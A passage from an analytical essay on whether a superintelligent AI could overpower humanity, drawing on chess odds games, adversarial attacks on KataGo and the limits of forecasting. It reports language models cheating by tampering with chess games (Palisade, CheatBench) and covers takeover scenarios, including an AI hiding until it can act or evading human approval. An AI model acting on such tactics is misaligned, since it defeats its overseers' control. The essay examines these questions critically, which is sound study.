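Fixed rules protect the stronger chess player as well as the weaker one. Someone losing to Stockfish can switch off the computer, and Stockfish can't prevent this because it models only the board. An agent with what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness could take the switch into account. It could also look for winning moves that its opponents hadn't thought of as part of the game.

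Palisade Research saw a small version of this in early 2025, a few months before its shutdown tests. It told seven language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any of them. TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, without any hint from the researchers. They interfered with the game instead of looking for better moves. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers prompted them, while o1 and o3-mini didn't try at all. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, called the numbers approximate because developers keep changing their models without announcing it.

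The wording of the task may explain part of this result. According to The Decoder, the researchers thought that describing the opponent as "powerful" might have been enough to trigger the behavior. They were also cautious about what the result meant, writing that "we are not there yet" about a scenario in which AI controls all military and civilian infrastructure (quoted in Morris, 2025, *Sore loser*).

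Later tests tried to make it clearer that agents were expected to play honestly. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents a favorable position in chess or Go against another model, in a setting that called for honest play, and left a clue that led to a game engine. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to use the engine, GPT-6 Astra did in 25% of games, GPT-6 Sol in 82%, and Grok 4.7 in all of them. Hopeless positions can't fully explain cheating, since these agents started with an advantage. Differences in capability can't fully explain it either, because some of the most capable models cheated least.

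Phan and colleagues reran another chess test from 2026, whose prompt asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence so that the agents had to show their chess ability against other players. An agent told to beat the best algorithms could reasonably think it was allowed to use one. Across the whole benchmark, explicitly telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it.

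Supporters can point to these results as evidence that AI systems look for options their designers overlooked. But o1-preview made Stockfish forfeit some games despite being a much weaker chess player. Once players can act outside the game, the better chess player is no longer guaranteed to win, and the outcome depends on who has more options there. People currently have many, including switching AI systems off and changing the laws under which companies run them.

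### Weaknesses that an opponent can't reach

Premise 1 requires an agent that plans better than people in every domain that matters, but an AI system may need less than that to win, judging by the chess engine Stockfish. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, an online post, describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them, so Black can hold the draw just by moving the king back and forth. Even a beginner can understand this position, which chess players call a fortress, but Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White. The fifty-move rule makes a game a draw after a long stretch without captures or pawn moves, and Stockfish changes its evaluation only when its search gets close enough to that point. Leela Chess Zero, which relies more on a neural network, does no better on such positions.

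A commenter replied that the flaw is probably fixable. Stockfish's developers test each change by having versions of the program play each other, and the extra strength from recognizing fortresses hasn't been worth the added complexity. The author accepted that this flaw might be fixable but thought it pointed to a deeper one, since Stockfish evaluates a position piece by piece while people can see it as a whole.

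Stockfish still beats every human player, because fortresses are rare and a human usually loses long before he can set one up. Similarly, an AI system could be worse than people at some tasks and still win a conflict, provided that its opponents couldn't make the conflict depend on those tasks. Critics who list things that AI systems do badly need to show that people could do this.

### A weakness that people could reach

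In Go, people found a weakness they could exploit in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat it. Their program could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. They trained it only on games against fixed copies of KataGo, so it became good at beating KataGo without becoming good at Go.

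The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked this tactic with a simple rule and trained another attacker with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

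More planning helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million steps, which would take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

This attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals, but human amateurs can beat the attacker. Since professionals beat amateurs, these results form a circle, which a single ranking such as Elo can't represent.

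People can also use the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other top programs.

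KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but began winning again after the researchers trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of KataGo and two repairs of their own. In one, attacker and defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won with versions of the ring trick. The December 2023 figure for 65,536 steps comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

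| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

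The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a fixed attack also takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But none of their defenses was as robust as a human player, who can easily learn to avoid the trap.

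These results are strong evidence against the claim that a better planner always wins. They also suggest that people could gain an advantage by studying copies of an AI system before a conflict to find situations in which it fails. But the researchers needed an enormous number of games against an opponent that never learned from its losses. As far as they know, Go players had not exploited this weakness, despite using KataGo since 2019. A superintelligence might adapt after the first surprise attack, or people might never get one to work.

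People have blind spots too, and an AI system could look for them. It couldn't play millions of practice games against a frozen copy of humanity, but it could learn from the huge written record of people's mistakes, and it could try the same approach on many people at once.

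## How large a disadvantage can better play overcome?

In a conflict with an AI system, people would start with nearly all the resources, so premise 4 depends on how large a disadvantage better planning can overcome. Chess offers the most thorough measurements of this, because strong players have long given weaker ones *piece odds*, which means the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

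Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. If an engine playing without one of its rooks scores evenly against a player rated 2300, the player's extra rook makes up for the whole difference in skill between them.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tried to find out how many extra pieces he needed to beat the chess engine Stockfish 14. He estimated his own rating at about 1100 on the international chess federation (FIDE) scale and Stockfish's at 3549. With the same starting pieces, his expected score under the Elo formula is about one point in 1.3 million games.

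One player reports that he lost only one game in ten when the chess engine Stockfish started without its queen. When it started without its two bishops, he won about half the games, though he describes only four. When it started without a rook, it beat him about 20 times in a row before he got a draw, and he needed about 30 more games to get his first win, a rate of roughly 2%. When it started without a knight, he lost every game.

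He tried to avoid large mistakes and traded pieces whenever he could. At queen odds he starts with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. If the players trade all their knights and bishops, he has 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

Rook odds were much harder for titotal than two-bishop odds, even though a rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so during the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces. By the time his extra rook came into play, he had usually lost most of his lead.

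Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had used a comparison with chess to argue that people can't expect to beat a superintelligence. In reply, titotal says that an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster. He concludes that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome, and that a less intelligent AI system working with people might defeat a much more intelligent one that had gone rogue.

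But an extra queen is worth much less to someone who plays badly. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when his father started without a queen. Titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near the level of international master (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, and about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake.

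This matters for the comparison with AI because people may be poor at real-world conflict. One commenter on the LessWrong forum version of titotal's post *When do brains beat brawn in chess* compared humanity's skill in the real world to that of a four-year-old playing a third game of chess. If that were right, people's extra resources would be worth very little. But it is only a guess, and people have much more practice at running armies and power grids than a four-year-old has at chess.

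### Why Stockfish is bad at giving odds

Other commenters pointed out that Stockfish isn't built for this task. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. This works very well with equal forces, but when the engine is a queen down, no move looks good against perfect replies. gwern therefore called titotal's results a lower bound on what skill can do. lc suggested using the huge collections of online games to build an engine that predicts the mistakes players of a given strength make.

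The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero (Leela) have since built something close to this. They began with a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine choose moves suited to a weaker opponent. In early 2024, the project's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put Leela's rapid rating on Lichess at about 1800 when playing at queen odds. Titotal's rapid rating was 1600, so the Elo formula predicts that he would have scored about 0.24 points per game against Leela, compared with about 0.9 against Stockfish. Even if the estimate for Leela was 200 points too high, he would only have broken even.

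With contempt alone, play got worse quickly as more pieces went missing, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), and a network that started without bishops seemed to play as if they were still on the board. The developers then trained networks specifically for odds. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, describes using games at knight odds between Leela and an engine that imitates strong human play. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, says that each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games. The side giving odds and the side imitating a person never swap colors, so the network learns to play well for one side and to predict human mistakes by the other.

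Matches against two grandmasters with almost identical ratings give an idea of how much the specialized network helped. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that David Navara beat the ordinary network with Contempt at knight odds in March 2024, winning six games, losing two and drawing two. In December, Awonder Liang played the specialized network at the same handicap and won only one game, losing six and drawing seven.

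### When more search makes an engine worse

Leela's strength at odds also depends heavily on how it models its opponent. It looks ahead by exploring possible moves and replies, and it spends more of its search on the ones that turn out well for whoever is playing them. Given enough time, it finds the correct reply to each of its own traps and stops setting them, so beyond a certain point more search made it weaker at odds rather than stronger.

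Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved this by limiting how good the imagined opponent can become. The engine searches normally on its own turns. On the opponent's turns, it searches normally for a set number of visits, then keeps drawing replies in the proportions it had tried them up to that point, even if some turn out to be bad.

Suppose a trap earns 1 point if the opponent makes the natural reply and 0 if they find the correct one, while a safe move earns 0.3 points on average. After a short search, the engine has tried the natural reply 60% of the time. If an ordinary search continues, it shifts toward the correct reply until the trap looks worth nothing, and the engine plays the safe move. If the share of natural replies is instead fixed at 60%, the engine values the trap at 0.6 and plays it. The trap is the better choice if real opponents fall for it more than 30% of the time.

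Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The table gives the engine's win rate.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The new search also improved Leela's results against people online by about 150 Elo points. The engine had the same pieces and played by the same rules as before, so the whole gain came from exploiting its opponents' weaknesses better.

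This approach relies on people's habits, so it leaves the engine more exposed if they change them. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, compares it to playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who always chooses rock. Always answering with paper wins until the opponent notices and switches to scissors. In chess, Leela will retreat a knight to a worse square to avoid a trade, for example. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish this, but people usually don't.

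### Rook odds in Jerusalem

The best slow-paced test so far took place in Jerusalem on November 29, 2025. Each human player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one of Kaufman's home computers. The organizers offered prize money for wins and draws, and the games took place in a chess club, where cheating is much harder than online. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela played 31 games starting without a rook and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166.

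These results correspond to a performance rating of 2321, which is the rating at which an ordinary player would be expected to score as Leela did. The Elo formula connects the two numbers:

expected human score = 1 / (1 + 10^((2321 − 2166)/400)) ≈ 0.29

The people won 5 of the 31 games and drew 8, for 9 points, which is also 0.29 per game. This agreement doesn't test the formula, because the performance rating was calculated from the score. But if Leela would perform at around 3600 with all its pieces, roughly the level of the best engines, the missing rook lowered its performance rating by about 1,300 points.

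With only 31 games, chance alone could have moved the performance rating by about 120 points in either direction. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings, so the performance rating may be too low. But anyone who won in the first round moved on to knight odds in the second, which took the most successful players out of the rook-odds games and may have raised the performance rating.

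The people who beat Leela did it much as titotal beat Stockfish, by simplifying into endgames they could win. But they had to play extremely well. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's analysis, and nobody won with less than 97%. Some people lost with scores of 90 to 92%. Kaufman found that Leela usually gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close, then won because of the opponent's smaller mistakes.

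A commenter in the LessWrong discussion, rated about 2100 on Lichess in fast games, beat Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first try. One game is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other evidence that winning with an extra rook is much harder against an engine trained to play without it.

### Less time to think

In faster games, even the strongest players usually lose to Leela at rook odds. From February 2025, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds per move. Its performance rating was 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela moves quickly in both cases, so the difference mostly reflects how much better people play when they have more time.

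Other matches show the same pattern. Kaufman reported several of the results below in a forum thread with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. He described the match with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
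|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, world number 2 | 3 min + 2 s per move | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | 60 min + 30 s per move | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s per move | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| A queen | Players rated over 3000 on Lichess | 1 min | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |

Caruana was a much stronger player than the 60-year-old Benjamin, but Benjamin had far longer to think. He won his first two games by keeping the position closed and the pawns symmetrical, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. He later settled for draws in two games where he was ahead in material. After the first day, the developers let Leela search 50% more positions per move, and it outscored him by one point over the remaining five games. Kaufman thought the improvement could be a coincidence.

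In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive fast games in which Leela started without its queen and the player started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so he allowed an extra second per move. Players then played more than 400 games at the slower pace. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14, though he had a losing score on his first day. The runner-up lost by 25 to 32.

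In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves little because people make too many simple errors in it. Kaufman agreed that Leela would perform several hundred points lower in long games, but said that strong players are hard to recruit for them and that undetected cheating would be more likely. Another participant noted that Leela can't even draw from such a position unless its opponent makes a mistake. This limits what the results show about perfect play, but people in a real conflict would make mistakes too.

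The blitz results apply more to a fast conflict between people and an AI system than to a slow one. In chess, a fast player still has to wait for the opponent's move. A commenter on titotal's post pointed out that an AI system that thinks much faster than people could act many times before they responded. People would then be closer to blitz players than to the players in Jerusalem, unless something else slowed the conflict down.

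### The forecast about a missing queen

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* used chess to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. It took AlphaZero's rating as about 3500 and a pawn as worth about 200 points, and estimated that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2500 should therefore "reliably crush" it. The Elo formula gives the grandmaster an expected score of 0.997.

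This was much too optimistic for fast chess. In March 2025, Kaufman estimated that if Leela started without its queen and each side had five minutes plus three seconds per move, a typical international master rated 2400 would beat it and a typical player rated 2300 would lose. If a player rated 2350 would break even, the grandmaster would score about 0.70 points per game.

The forecast may still be about right for slow games. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating is roughly 600 points lower in slow games than in blitz. If the same gap applied at queen odds, Leela would perform at about 1750 in slow games, and the grandmaster would score about 0.99 points per game. Nobody has shown that the gap is the same at queen odds, but if it were, titotal would still be right that a strong player with enough time should be able to keep the advantage of an extra queen against the best engine now available.

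The forecast wrongly treated a pawn's value as a fixed number of rating points. Leela Chess Zero's developers found that each extra point of handicap lowered Leela's performance by only about 70 Elo points. At that rate, giving up a queen instead of a knight lowers performance by about 420 points, compared with 1,200 at the forecast's rate. Kaufman's own blitz estimates put the difference at 650. The pieces' nominal values can also mislead. Kaufman now values a rook at about 4 pawns at the start of the game instead of the usual 5, for much the same reason that titotal found his extra rook so hard to use.

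### Who plays Leela online, and who stops

By December 2025, Leela had played more than a million odds games, nearly all on Lichess. These games aren't a fair sample of what people can do. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning get bored or move on to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing are interested enough to continue. Many also copy Leela's speed and play too fast. The games don't affect anyone's rating, so players may resign early and ask for another. One user played more than a thousand games, which produced a spike in the results for players of that rating.

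The post's author guesses that these effects inflate estimates of Leela's strength by a couple of hundred points. If Kaufman's estimate at queen odds were 200 points too high, the grandmaster in the forecast would score about 0.88 in blitz instead of 0.70, but he would still lose far more often than the forecast implied.

Practice can also help the human players. One player with a Lichess blitz rating of around 2470 lost his first games at queen odds, worked out how to play against Leela, and passed 50% after about 70 games. Leela learned from games against an average of many players and doesn't adapt to its current opponent, so only the human learns from their games together. An engine that studied each opponent's past games might do better, but the developers haven't built one.

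Some handicaps are too large for even the current Leela to overcome. A reader who had played only about 15 normal games of chess played against it when it had no bishops or knights. After nine games, one of them a stalemate, he won by developing his pieces, keeping them defended and trading whenever he was ahead. Leela had too few pieces to keep the position complicated.

### What would correspond to a queen?

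These results count against the idea that a large material advantage makes people safe. Over about two years, volunteers using mostly home computers greatly raised the handicap that Leela could overcome, largely by teaching it how people make mistakes. A superintelligence could presumably learn this too. If so, an estimate based on a system that assumes perfect opponents would understate the danger.

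But the results count against the claim that a superintelligence would certainly win from any starting position. Leela is far better at chess than a near-beginner, yet it still lost when its handicap was too large. Search-contempt increased the handicap Leela could overcome but didn't remove the limit.

Neither point shows how large people's advantage would have to be. According to titotal, an advantage equivalent to an extra queen in chess would take far more than 30% more people, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. He adds that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favor the more intelligent side. But an AI system that people caught early might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity and servers.

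One critic on LessWrong thought we learned essentially nothing about this threshold from the experiment, because chess differs from the world in too many ways. Another commenter defended it as an easy first test, since it would have been a reason to worry if Stockfish had kept winning from hopeless positions. They can both be right, because chess shows that skill and material can make up for each other, but how much skill it takes to offset a given loss of material depends on the players, the time they have and the pieces involved, even when the rules stay the same.

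In Go, the handicap a player can overcome can change completely once someone finds a weakness in their play. The same critic said that KataGo, on an ordinary computer, can give the world's best players three or four extra stones and still have an even game. Yet the Go expert who had learned the ring trick could give KataGo nine stones and win.

Chess also forces the side without a queen to start playing at once. Several commenters thought that a competent AI system in an equally bad position would hide and wait instead. People would then have to find the system before they could use their greater resources against it, and they might not find it as early as titotal's scenario requires.

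## Why might strategy in the world be harder to master than strategy in games?

A chess engine can win without some of its pieces because extra calculation keeps improving its moves. Many critics of premise 4 doubt that extra ability would help as much outside games. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make the fullest case for this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay written when GPT-3 was current. They expect AI systems to surpass people at programming, hacking and parts of science, and they grant for the sake of argument that a system could be far better than everyone in many fields. But they doubt that it would have a large advantage in long-term strategy, such as running a company for a decade or taking over the world. They also expect people to have their own AI systems, which would narrow the gap.

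### Forecasts get worse for everyone

A plan depends on forecasts of what each step will lead to. Barak and Edelman argue that these forecasts get worse as the plan extends further into the future, until even the best forecaster can do no better than a simple rule of thumb and extra ability no longer helps.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an article for the research group AI Impacts, uses the weather as its main example of the limits of prediction. A detailed simulation of the atmosphere easily beats a crude one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. The article puts the limit at about ten days, after which the simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate record.

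Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI systems to have the largest advantage in work that people can check once it is finished. Engineers can test a bridge's design before anyone builds it, but nobody can confidently judge a company's ten-year strategy until the company has carried it out. An AI chief executive might recommend a plan that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, can be explained only by an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that a board would trust such a plan, or that it would work, because events that aren't in the tree keep happening.

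### How much does better measurement buy?

In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every interval. After *n* intervals it is 2^*n* times as large as at the start, so measuring the starting point 1,000 times more finely extends the forecast by

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 intervals

Measuring it a million times more finely adds only about 20. More intelligence could help someone build better instruments, but each improvement adds less time than one might expect.

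In AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round disks. If each disk has radius *R* and the gap between disks is *L*, each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by at least 2*L*/*R*. With a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, that is a factor of 5. Someone who could aim the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, would be off by 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so they couldn't tell whether the ball would hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics rules out aiming much more precisely, however intelligent the player is.

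But someone who could aim only to within a tenth of a millimeter would reach the same error after 3 or 4 bounces. If the two played each other, the player with atomic precision would nearly always keep the ball in play for longer. A side can win a conflict by being better than its opponent, even without perfect foresight, so a low limit on how well anyone can predict protects people only if they are already close to that limit. Weather forecasters with supercomputers may be fairly close. It is much less clear how close people are when they judge what a rival government or a crowd will do.

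Skilled players also avoid the parts of the game they can't predict. Heninger describes professionals who catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* thought this conceded the main point, and argued that there is no general relationship between how hard an environment is to model many steps ahead and how much power an agent can have in it.

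That is right in general, but it doesn't show that an AI system could avoid unpredictability in a conflict with people. Pinball players can trap the ball because the machine has flippers. A war or a political crisis may have no equivalent, and the side that benefits from confusion can try to create more of it.

An agent can sometimes profit from a process it can't predict in detail. A casino doesn't know where the roulette ball will land, but it knows the odds and makes money over thousands of spins. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, though in more complicated systems the statistics can also change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behavior impossible to predict, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control one particular person for long. This unpredictability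 would matter less to an agent that needed cooperation from some fraction of a large group, no matter which members.

### Plans that change along the way

Barak and Edelman's objection works best against a plan that depends on a long chain of predicted moves. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each goes as expected 80% of the time. If a single surprise ruins the plan, it succeeds 11% of the time. A planner that can recover from half of the surprises succeeds 35% of the time, and one that can recover from nine out of ten succeeds 82% of the time.

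The planner in this example notices sooner when something has gone wrong and has kept enough money, time or allies in reserve to try something else, but it never gets better at forecasting. Chess engines also recalculate after every move instead of committing to a plan at the start. Uncertainty about the distant future may therefore make long plans less useful and quick adaptation more useful, and a system that thinks faster than people would probably be good at adapting.

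People can adapt too, and they would start with far more resources in reserve. But the example shows that skill can still matter when long forecasts fail.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI system has to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage over people, while Barak and Edelman have to argue that no such strategy exists. This is a fair point against anyone who claims that people would certainly win. But an agent that can't forecast well may also be unable to tell which of its plans will work. If a failed attempt would alert people and get the system switched off, it can try only one plan, so having a hundred candidates helps little. The objection is stronger if the agent can test parts of a plan with little risk, or fail without anyone noticing.

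### Learning without a reset

Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term strategy is hard to learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. If the reward comes only at the end of a long series of actions, and any of them can lead to a dead end, the system rarely gets useful feedback. With a 10% chance of a dead end at each step, 35% of attempts reach a reward 10 steps away, 0.5% reach one 50 steps away, and about 1 in 38,000 reach one 100 steps away.

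Games reduce this problem because they allow few moves at a time and a program can return to an earlier position to try a different move, whereas a company can't go back to last March to see what would have happened if it had cut its prices. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, taught itself Go in days, while people need years to reach that level if they ever do. But it limits its claim that computers play better and learn faster to "the narrow domain of zero-sum board games".

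A system can work around being unable to restart the world like a game in several ways. AlphaZero learned to estimate from a position who was likely to win, so it didn't have to search to the end of every game. A strategist can similarly judge a plan by whether it is bringing in money, allies or information, although these signs can mislead. A system can also study what other people tried and practice parts of the task, which is how people acquire most of their skills.

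Developers now widely use reinforcement learning to train language models to write code and solve mathematical problems, so Barak and Edelman's statement that it had very limited success outside games and other simple settings is out of date. However, a computer can often check within minutes whether code runs or an answer is correct. These successes are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can teach strategies whose results take years to appear.

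### Chief executives, politicians and doctors

If quick thinking were the key to successful leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from roughly the top 0.1% of people in cognitive ability, or about three standard deviations above average. They compare this prediction with data from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men, whose cognitive scores come from army entrance exams.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
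|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than every group of leaders, yet the chief executives of large companies earn three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman add that companies could afford to hire cleverer chief executives if doing so would pay off. They conclude that the skills these tests measure matter less for long-term decisions than for medicine or law.

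The data don't fit this conclusion perfectly. Among chief executives, the average score rises with the size of the company. It's also unclear which jobs have the longest planning horizons. Another reader of the essay pointed out that many companies focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election, while mathematicians may pursue a research program for decades before it produces a proof.

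Leaders may also need many qualities at once. Suppose success depends equally on 12 independent traits, one of which is cognitive ability. People who are three standard deviations above average overall would then average 3/√12, or 0.87, standard deviations above average on each trait. Chief executives of large companies are almost exactly that far above average in cognitive ability. Yet raising cognitive ability alone by ten standard deviations would still raise the overall measure by 10/√12, or about 2.9, standard deviations.

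This calculation depends on extra ability continuing to help at the same rate, which Barak and Edelman deny. The Swedish data can't settle that disagreement because the averages in the table all lie between 0.4 and 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The data are reasonable evidence that a somewhat cleverer person doesn't automatically gain more power, but we can infer very little from them about abilities far outside the human range, or about a system that is also better than people at negotiating and leading, as premise 1 requires.

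### Capability and power

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think arguments about superintelligence put too much weight on intelligence. They say power is what matters, in the sense used in premise 4. People have gained most of their power through tools and technology, and better tools can add to it without anyone's brain changing.

In a talk based on *AI as Normal Technology*, his paper with Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limits on what people can do. In chess, people are limited by how much they can calculate, so a computer that calculates more can beat them easily. In writing, the limit is intrinsic to the task. In medical research, people are limited by what they know. Someone who doesn't know how a drug affects the liver may not work it out from first principles, however long they think. Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like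 chess". He and Kapoor also predict that AI systems won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan gives radiology as one example of how capability can fail to produce the expected effect. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. The profession is now projected to grow for decades. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists still outperform AI at any identified capability.

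Laws, budgets, professional rules and people's trust affect what a capable system can do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later article on the same framework, argues that many limits on AI systems' power are outside the systems, so the systems can't remove these limits by improving their own design. But many of the limits depend on people following rules. A hospital waits for approval before it uses a new program, while a misaligned agent might look for ways around the approval. People could also remove the limits if giving AI systems more authority were profitable.

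*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that games like Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong intuitions because they isolate and reward one kind of strategic reasoning. Political power depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. On this view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government he leads legitimate.

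Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* uses the Second World War to make a similar point. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi helped build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Their discoveries strengthened Roosevelt and Churchill, who controlled the factories, money and people needed to use them.

This is good evidence that brilliance at physics or mathematics doesn't bring political power by itself. It is weaker evidence about a conflict, because Fermi and Turing wanted the Allies to win and weren't trying to take control from their leaders. If gaining people's trust is a skill, an agent that satisfies premise 1 is better at it than any politician, so a critic who doubts that AI systems could become that good is rejecting premise 1. To reject premise 4, a critic has to argue that even the most skillful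 agent couldn't gain enough trust or authority, perhaps because people would refuse to give either to a machine.

In the more recent *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement of the kind Good described. He takes that possibility seriously but still thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim is about jobs rather than conflict, though, and slow adoption across the economy wouldn't necessarily prevent a single system from becoming dangerous.

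### Discoveries that require experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to gain much of its power from new science. Their "best wild guess" is that it would take less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" well enough to design new forms of life. Understanding AI replies that some systems are too complicated for anyone to predict by thinking, so researchers have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. The article also sees a tension between their book's argument that nobody can predict the details of what evolution or AI training will produce and its expectation that a superintelligence could predict living organisms well enough to redesign them.

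Faster thinking can speed up research only so much, because experiments still take time. Suppose a project needs 12 months of thinking and 12 months of experiments. A researcher who thinks 1,000 times faster would finish in just over 12 months instead of 24. If better judgment also lets them skip three quarters of the experiments, the project takes about 3 months. Running several experiments at once could shorten it further, but that needs more equipment and more people or robots to operate it.

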